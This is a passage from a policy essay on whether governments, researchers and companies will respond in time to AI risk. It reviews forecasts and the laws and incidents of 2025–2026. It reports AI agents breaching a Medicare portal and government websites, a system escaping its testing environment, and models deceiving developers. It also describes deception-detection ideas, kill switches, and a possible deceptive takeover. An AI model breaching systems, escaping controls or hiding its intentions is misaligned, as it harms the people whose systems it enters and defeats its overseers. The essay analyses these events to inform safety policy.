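Costs like these burden start-ups far more than the largest AI companies, so who has to comply matters most. Only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so a law can apply only to them. Alexander is far more critical of laws like Colorado's AI Act, which requires yearly assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions.

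### Rules that could help safety research

Some proposals would slow AI development without stopping it and give safety researchers more resources. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

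Belrose might object that alignment and capability research are almost inseparable, so a company could relabel one as the other. The AI Futures Project agrees that regulators would find them hard to tell apart. It proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share, so a company that used this share to improve its own models would also help its competitors. Outside researchers would also see work that companies now keep private, although a company might leave its best methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them.

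Because development continues under such a rule, models would keep improving and researchers would keep getting new ones to study. Progress could still jump if the government dropped the rule overnight. In Gan's version, capability research gets 7.7% of computing power instead of its usual 50%, and restoring the full share would make research about two and a half times faster. The government therefore needs to both introduce and lift the rule gradually. If safety research were useless, the slowdown would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model.

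Safety research can also grow without a slowdown. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers taking the computing power it needs from customers instead of from capability research. In his scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over 18 months, every new model arrives on time, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The size of the benefit depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

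Many people who already work with the strongest models have the feedback that Belrose considers essential, and they still want the option of slowing down. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the American government to help build the tools to slow development if it becomes necessary, though they did not ask for an immediate pause. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up.

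Disclosure laws can also widen outsiders' access. Under SB 53, developers must publish a summary of each new frontier model's capabilities and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. The law also sets up a consortium to create a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing, according to a California Assembly analysis. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals for federal legislation include evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's.

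Reports to the government help outside researchers less. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records laws, partly to protect trade secrets and security. The state publishes only a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names. A researcher could learn from the summary that models had deceived their developers, but it probably wouldn't give enough detail to reproduce the failure or test a remedy.

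## Why others expect institutions to respond in time

Institutional optimists think that *q*, the chance that society fails to contain a misaligned system, is small. Many accept that regulators can be captured, heavy-handed or slow, but still expect society to react before the damage becomes irreversible. Governments may pass safety rules, researchers may correct faults while AI systems are still too weak to do much harm, and better defences may limit the damage a system or a criminal can do. Each of these mechanisms depends on different people and could fail while the others worked.

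### Governments regulating by default

Barnett's argument in late 2023 was about governments. He objected to stories of AI catastrophe in which the public barely notices the danger. In one of them, someone uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the news fades as quickly as news of an oil spill. Barnett thought people would be far more alarmed, because oil spills are familiar, while AI is poorly understood and gets more powerful every year. In 2023, when AI was still fairly harmless, there had already been an American executive order, a British summit on AI safety, an open letter calling for a pause and a statement by leading scientists about the risk of extinction.

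He expected substantial regulation to come by default, for three reasons:

1. People think ahead, and they frequently rely on well-informed experts.
2. AI will become more capable continuously and noticeably over years, so researchers will have time to study each model's failures and demonstrate them to others.
3. Not being killed by AI is a natural thing for people to care about.

Barnett gave a 60% to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a realistic simulation, check its answers with a separate lie detector, or alter its weights to get it "drunk" and then question it. If deception proved very hard to detect, he expected evidence of this to accumulate and regulators to adjust.

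The forecast covers only whether a law will exist. If the chance of a law is 75%, the middle of his range, and the tests it requires have an even chance of exposing a deceptive model, the chance of getting a law that exposes one is about 38%. Barnett didn't claim that any of the methods was foolproof. He also gave long-term drift in the values of AI systems as an example of a problem that society might not solve by default.

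His third reason has held up well. In five national polls in 2026, 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). But public concern doesn't automatically become law. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and any bill from the new Congress will have to survive his veto (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

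Barnett also inferred that the 2023 reaction had needed no special push from campaigners, because it came so soon after impressive new language models. This is less convincing, since AI safety groups had organised both the open letter and the extinction statement. If some of the response depended on those groups, other campaigners can't safely assume that it will continue without their own help.

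### Researchers correcting faults as they appear

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects much of the protection to come from researchers like himself. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, held in August 2019 when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, he gave a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI wouldn't cause human extinction by working against people. He assumed no extra effort from longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future and were already prominent in work on AI risk. Shah called the figure extremely rough. It left out misuse, and he hadn't yet adjusted it for other researchers' opinions. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Bergal (2019), one of his interviewers, described 90% as unusually high. The remaining 10% is still ten times Belrose and Pope's estimate.

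Shah's main reason was that AI would develop gradually. Systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers would correct the underlying fault instead of patching over it and releasing the system again. He gave the example of fairness, which attracted a great deal of research once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. His example is good evidence that researchers will work on a known fault, but it doesn't show that a company would withdraw a profitable system until researchers had fixed it.

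Shah was leading alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind by the time Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 4 December 2025. He still thought catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely, and still expected to see many of the problems in advance. He took little comfort from the good behaviour of current models, which is Garriga-Alonso's main evidence. His original worry was about systems whose reasoning people can't follow, and he said current models hadn't yet tested anyone's ability to oversee such systems.

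Shah's description of Google also gives reason to doubt that researchers will simply fix the problems they find. A change that makes the company's Gemini model safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else, so developers can make only a few safety improvements at a time. Shah's team advises on releases, but the chief executive can overrule it. Shah doesn't want a veto. He would like outside experts to examine AI companies closely over long periods, and he agreed with Wiblin that central banks' supervision of commercial banks is almost exactly the right model.

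Shah's position therefore falls between the two kinds of optimism. Researchers who correct a fault before a system becomes dangerous lower *p*, the chance of a misaligned system. But they need managers who listen, and Shah thinks outsiders should check that the managers do.

### Making society harder to damage

Resilience can work even if nobody has corrected the AI system. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe adaptation as a cycle that society has to keep repeating:

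1. Identify and assess the risks that AI creates or makes worse.
2. Look for possible responses and compare their costs and benefits.
3. Put the best responses into practice, measure whether they work, and start again.

They divide the responses into avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or less attractive; defence, which stops it from succeeding; and remedy, which limits the damage if it does. Take a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid. Police forces in several countries could cooperate to find and prosecute the attackers (avoidance), while the grid's operator uses AI to find and repair flaws in its software (defence). If the attack succeeds anyway, hospitals can switch to backup power while engineers follow a restart plan they have practised (remedy).

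Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because doing so seems more efficient. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes work, require human approval for some decisions, and remove AI systems from roles where they do harm.

They want these measures to complement controls on AI models, which they expect to become less effective as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

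Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience the centre of their policy. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute sorts resilience measures into four groups:

- Protection for the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Groundwork for later defences, such as research on risks, transparency requirements and more technical experts in government.
- Direct safeguards, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
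- Measures that spread power more widely, such as open models and several regulators instead of one.

The authors expect everything in the first three groups to help however AI develops. Spreading power would help if AI remains a normal technology, but it might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still cautiously support spreading power, and would be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so changing course would prevent only later releases.

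### What Narayanan and Kapoor would leave unrestricted

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI is affecting jobs slowly, as a normal technology would, but thinks its dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies can sell. They use three marks to identify such a measure: it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that the more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

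The two essays together support some government measures and oppose others.

| Measure | Their position | Their main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, auditing, and legal protection for safety researchers | Support | People with very different views of AI can agree on these |
| Public investment in defence | Support | It reduces harm from any source, including people without AI |
| Voluntary testing before release | Accept, if done well | Defenders get more time to prepare |
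| Export controls on chips | Regard as modest | Countries often restrict sensitive exports, but open models and online services weaken the effect |
| Licences for powerful models, and bans on open weights | Oppose | These are hard to enforce, concentrate the market and leave society relying on one barrier |

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose licences and bans mainly because they expect limits on release to delay the spread of AI capabilities by only a few months. The effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has been very costly, but governments could at least partly enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are well known, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. To extend the delay, governments would have to restrict open models and online access to the strongest closed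 ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish or where they may work. If someone then discovered a much cheaper way to train models, a country that had relied on the restrictions would have few other defences.

The argument depends partly on the policy it is meant to settle. Open models are close behind the best ones because some companies choose to publish their models and governments allow it. A widely enforced ban might widen the gap, although Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that no government could get enough others to join.

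They are encouraged by the history of computer security. For years, programs called fuzzers have found software flaws by feeding in huge numbers of unusual inputs, which they do far better than people. Anyone could download fuzzers, including criminals, but defenders became their main users because they had better access to the systems being tested. Defenders had fared worse earlier, when the first self-spreading programs, called worms, caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI may again upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, with schools, hospitals and power grids among the most exposed targets.

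### Acting early or acting late

Dean Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Ball said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". He thinks the government should respond to an impulse that comes from the people.

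Ball gave superintelligence an 80% to 90% chance of arriving within 20 years, but he favors waiting to regulate AI. He worries that early rules will commit a country to the wrong path while nobody knows what the technology will look like. For example, developers want AI systems that can learn new skills on the job. Today's oversight methods might need little change for a system that does this by keeping an enormous record of everything it has seen, but a system that rewrites its own weights as it works would pose very different risks.

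Ball makes exceptions for threats that experts already understand well. Future quantum computers could break the encryption that protects most online communication, so governments have already set standards for replacements. Ball would also act early on biosecurity and cybersecurity, and he supports transparency rules and whistleblower protection. He opposed California's SB 1047, but changed his mind about the need for some regulation when OpenAI released a model that could reason at length. He then supported SB 53.

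Wiblin objected that a government waiting for the last possible moment to act may miss it, and that officials could learn from an early law's mistakes. Ball answered that imposing a policy on many people requires more confidence than making a decision for oneself. If he were only 60% or 70% sure of how AI would develop, he said, he would bet on that forecast in financial markets but wouldn't base a law on it.

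They were arguing over a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, businesses and people have come to depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

Governments have restricted some technologies too much and regulated others too late. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Regulators have been slow to act on social media, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say.

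Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct later. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for AI, similarly suggests that governments prepare to regulate so that they can respond to many possible futures. Clark (2026) lists its main measures in *Import AI 456*, including company reports to government, outside audits to verify those reports, information-sharing between governments, and flexible definitions. These measures would help officials who don't yet know what to regulate more than those who know but can't get a law passed.

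### Four shared assumptions

All these arguments for expecting a timely response rely to some extent on the same four assumptions:

1. Harm from AI appears gradually.
2. People can see it and trace it to its cause.
3. Society can reverse it.
4. Institutions learn faster than the danger grows.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of gradual change comes mainly from the economy. Electricity brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and their employees' work around it. But attackers don't need to reorganise a workplace to use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. Shah raises the separate problem that if AI systems take over most AI research, progress may become very fast by the calendar, even if it remains smooth relative to the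 computing power and labour that go into it. Even if each improvement were modest, ten in a month would seem sudden to a legislature.

Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't worry much even about very fast research, because they think the risks come mainly from deploying AI, not developing it. The incidents of summer 2026 count against this. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out that the models that attacked government websites in Australia and the United States were unreleased, like those behind the Hugging Face hack. Slow, careful adoption of AI by hospitals and banks doesn't prevent an accident inside an AI company. But these were limited failures that came to light before any catastrophe, as Shah had predicted in 2019.

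Some technologies cause more visible harms than others. After a car crash, investigators can usually work out whether the product was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Cruise, an American self-driving car company, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media does, so the companies behind it have felt less pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to gather evidence early.

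A deceptive AI system would be harder to spot than either. In 2019, Shah said he would be very surprised if AI deceived people badly enough to cause extinction without anyone first catching a lesser deception. Researchers have since caught leading models deceiving people in tests, which supports his view. But in 2025 he acknowledged that a system might behave well until it was strong enough to take over. Safety methods developed on weaker systems would then have to work the first time they were used on such a system.

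When the stakes are highest, the weakest assumption is that harm can be reversed. Bernardi and colleagues concede that some harms could become permanent if society fails to check them even briefly. Ball made a similar point about misuse when he joked that he looked forward to suing the terrorist responsible for a pandemic. Resilience can make a takeover by a misaligned system less likely by stopping smaller failures from growing, but if one happened, nobody could complete the third step of the adaptation cycle and start again.

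### How much time a warning gives

Institutions have to act between the first clear warning and the point at which damage becomes unrecoverable. If the worst damage that AI could do doubles at a steady rate, the length of that period is:

**time to respond = doubling time × log₂(unrecoverable damage ÷ damage in the first warning)**

If the first clear warning does 1% of the damage that would leave society unable to recover, the potential damage must double about 6.6 times to reach that level. Institutions have about 6.6 years to respond if it doubles every year, and about 20 months if it doubles every three months. If a system hides its intentions until it can win, there is no clear warning and institutions have no time to respond.

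Institutions have sometimes reacted quickly. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Automated trading probably played a part. By June, regulators had approved circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor use this as an example of regulators adapting to a new danger. The circumstances were favourable, though, because everyone saw the crash and one specialised agency already had the power to act.

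Smoking is a less encouraging case. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, health warnings appeared on packets in 1971, and England banned smoking in enclosed workplaces and public places in 2007. The first two assumptions largely held, because the harm was gradual and statisticians could measure it. The response still took decades. Bernardi and colleagues cite smoking as a warning and think harm from AI will often be harder to trace, because AI contributes to it less directly.

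American institutions may also be poorly equipped to learn quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the country is "not great at normal policymaking". Over decades, it has accumulated procedures and given more people the power to block decisions. This hurts resilience more than most policies, because resilience requires many public bodies to cooperate. By May 2026, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing requirements, which people on both sides of the debate support.

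In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare American technology policy to software that programmers have patched too often. The government stretches laws written for other industries instead of passing laws suited to new technologies, and each workaround makes the next one harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to rebuild the system and create an expert agency.

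This admission weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case against licensing, because they offer resilience as the alternative. If the government can't deliver resilience, opposing licences leaves the country with neither protection. They themselves warn that policymakers who don't invest in resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

Nobody can yet say how much resilience would be enough. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) tested a way to measure it, using public data on Australia in areas such as health emergencies and computer security. They found specific areas to improve, including medical stockpiles and the screening of orders for chemical and biological materials. But they had no baseline for judging whether Australia's defences were adequate. Without one, a government can't tell whether the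 measures it has taken are keeping up.

Shah thinks AI may widen the gap. If AI speeds up the research that makes models more capable, he expects it to speed up safety research too, because the two involve similar work. Governing AI takes different skills, and he doubts most officials will want to hand much of the work to AI. Ball saw some willingness in Washington, where he says young staff members routinely use chatbots, often through personal accounts, to get around slow official systems. Some agencies that had cut their workforce had unspent salary money, but they couldn't use it for AI because that money had to come from a separate technology budget.

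## How well governments have kept pace so far

The laws, orders and incidents of 2025 and 2026 are a first test of whether governments respond to AI in time. Useful facts about each response are what prompted it, how long it took and whether it is binding.

The US federal government has passed little AI legislation. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, listed only one enacted law in mid-June, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That law deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones. The binding safety rules written for developers of the most capable models come from the states.

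### State laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, 15 months after Governor Newsom vetoed the more demanding SB 1047. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is taking longer to come into force. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

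Neither state waited for an accident before legislating. New York lawmakers wrote in the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". This fits Barnett's expectation that people would think ahead.

New York uses the same thresholds as California, so its heaviest duties also fall on the largest developers. Those companies will have to:

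- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new model before releasing it;
- send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally;
- report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California allows 15 days to report an ordinary incident. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York exempts academic institutions. That exemption removes one worry about open research.

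The penalties are small for large developers. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By August 2026, Anthropic was taking in $1 million about every eight minutes. Public embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits may do more than the fines to make large developers comply.

### The federal order against state laws

While states were writing these rules, the White House was trying to stop them. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its stated concern was that 50 different sets of state rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and slow the country in a race with its adversaries.

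Trump's executive order can't repeal state AI laws, so it relies on pressure. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI.

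New York went ahead anyway, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. The legislature finished passing the amended version on 11 March 2026, the day the Commerce Department's 90-day period ended. Illinois lawmakers passed a similar bill shortly before June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The order may still have discouraged other states, but that effect is harder to detect.

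An institutional optimist would see the order as a reason to keep the states' powers, because a state legislature can still act if the federal government is slow or opposed. The administration's complaint about conflicting rules would have been stronger if it had produced a national standard to replace them, but none existed a year after the order.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has produced several proposals. On 4 June 2026 a group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models,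 though they could still regulate how people use them.

The sponsors presented this as moving the best state rules to the national level. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws among those the draft would "federalize". The draft also proposes $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, up from $15 million now. That would partly address the worry that officials know too little to check companies' work.

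Critics objected mainly to the three-year preemption of state laws. If a new danger in AI development appeared in the second year, states could do nothing about it unless Congress acted first. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

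Trahan and Obernolte revised the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements include independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill would now override state rules only on the catastrophic risks it covers, a change that won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to a later release from her office. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, also had concerns about the draft, but she called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

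Seven weeks is quick for legislators to listen to critics and rewrite a major bill. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

The bill also came during the summer's incidents. One of its sponsors, Representative Erin Houchin, pointed out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week. A separate bill, unveiled on 23 July, was a more direct response. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as following an "unprecedented" cyber incident. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

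Progress after that was slower. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still showed no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the terms under discussion. Developers would have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government should have, and nobody had published a text.

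On 19 November, Trahan released revisions to the FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act. That bill would require safety frameworks and incident reporting, with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. States could add stronger protections. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

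Any of these proposals that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress and decide which bills get a hearing. But overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they would need many Republican votes for anything Trump opposed. A bill like the SAFE AI Act, which would leave states free to go further, conflicts directly with his 2025 order.

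### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union started earlier than the United States and has gone further. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Those rules have applied since August 2025. Developers of these models can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or nearly $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's revenue in August.

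The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems have fallen behind schedule. These duties cover AI used for decisions such as hiring and lending, and most were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, moved to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A major reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready.

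If the new date holds, the first of these duties will take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal. The delay is only weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because the postponed rules mostly concern ordinary systems that make unfair or unsafe decisions. It is better evidence about administrative capacity, because the EU had the law and political agreement but still couldn't finish the technical details on time.

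The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The ban started applying in December, little more than four months after the amendment took effect (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Legislators find it easier to act against visible harms that they can trace to a particular product.

### Responses to the incidents of 2026

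Much of the harm from misbehaving AI agents was harder to see. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

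The American state laws probably wouldn't have shortened that delay. Under New York's definition, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer can also count if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A breach with minor effects and no such deception wouldn't qualify. Even if an incident is reportable, the report goes to New York officials, who may pass it on to other agencies but don't have to warn the foreign government whose system the agent entered.

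This is a serious gap for the institutional argument, which relies on small failures as warnings of large ones. A law that requires reports only of deaths or enormous losses will miss many early warnings. A much lower threshold could overwhelm officials with trivial reports, but unauthorised entry into someone else's computer system is serious enough to report and can be clearly defined.

OpenAI acted much faster than any legislature. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes the changes it made, including a central system that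 can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Institutional optimists can fairly count these pauses as evidence for their view, because they expect companies as well as governments to respond. But the company that had the accident decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Its competitors could keep training during the pause, which gives any company a reason to keep its next pause short.

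California then moved toward giving the state such powers. In September, Newsom responded to alarm over rogue AI incidents by ordering agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under the resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, the state would write baseline standards and require independent testing during training as well as before release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

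These recommendations bind nobody until the legislature acts, and Newsom will have left office by then. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026)). Newsom has already signed two related laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors.

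Criminals' use of AI tests a different part of society's defences. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, though it is unclear how many of the attacks involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

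The British agency found that the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, but not novel. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for strengthening defences. It also shows that many organisations hadn't followed the advice, and a warning doesn't require them to do so.

### How long the responses took

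| Response | What prompted it | Time taken | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Concern about future risks | 15 months from the veto of SB 1047 to taking effect | Developers of the most capable models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Concern about future risks | About 18 months from first passage to taking effect | The same group, from January 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Expected harm from AI in sensitive uses | Over six and a half years from proposal to the first new deadline | Nobody until December 2027 |
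| "Kill switch" bill in the House | A hack by an OpenAI model | Days | Nobody |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model's access to the internet | No legislation needed, and the pause lasted 11 days | Only OpenAI, by its own choice |
| California's November recommendations | The summer's incidents | Two months from the governor's order | Nobody until lawmakers act |
| British warning on cyberattacks | A rise in attacks since September | Under three months | Nobody |

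The quick responses were mostly voluntary or had no legal force, while the laws that bind developers took more than a year. The main exception was the export control order that led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) says the order was issued because researchers had discovered that people could get around the models' safeguards. American officials can evidently stop a product without a new law when they think an existing power allows it. But they began to relax this order after two weeks, so it is a better example of emergency action than of lasting protection.

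Someone who trusts institutions can point to how far the debate moved in six months. The June draft in the House relied mainly on published frameworks, and the July bill made independent audits a central requirement. By September senators were discussing a power to block releases, and by November California was considering limits on AI that designs its own successors. Politicians from both parties sponsored the main federal bills, and the incidents that prompted them did limited damage. So far, events have roughly followed the sequence Shah and Barnett expected, in which small failures alarm people while there is still time to act.

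The less favourable reading is that alarm hasn't yet produced much protection. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They complained that neither lawmakers nor the public could meaningfully see what unreleased models could do. In the Medicare breach, for example, a national government didn't know about an intrusion into its own health system for about three months.

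New York took 18 months just to bring a bill into force after both chambers had passed it. Whether such a delay is tolerable depends on how quickly the danger grows. If the worst damage AI could do doubles every year, it grows less than threefold in that time. If it doubles every three months, it grows 64-fold, and a law prompted by a first harmful incident arrives in time only if that incident did less than about 1.6% of the damage that would put society beyond recovery. The record is therefore stronger evidence that governments notice AI risk than that they will respond in time.

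Barnett forecast a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would have rules on detecting AI deception before 2035. No federal law requires such detection yet, so the forecast remains open. The RAISE Act covers part of the problem by requiring developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them, but they can report only the deception they notice.

About three of the forecast's eleven years have passed. If the chance of such a law were the same every year, a 75% forecast would imply about a 12% chance each year and a 69% chance of no law by now. The chance of one in the remaining eight years would now be about 64%. But Barnett expected the pressure for rules to grow as AI became more powerful, and events in 2026 support that. Three early years without a law should therefore lower his estimate by less than this calculation suggests, and the bipartisan bills are a reason to raise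 it.

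## What follows if either premise is wrong

Two people can both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and want opposite laws, because one trusts the technology and the other trusts institutions. We can use invented numbers to work out what each could lose by being wrong.

### The same 1% under opposite policies

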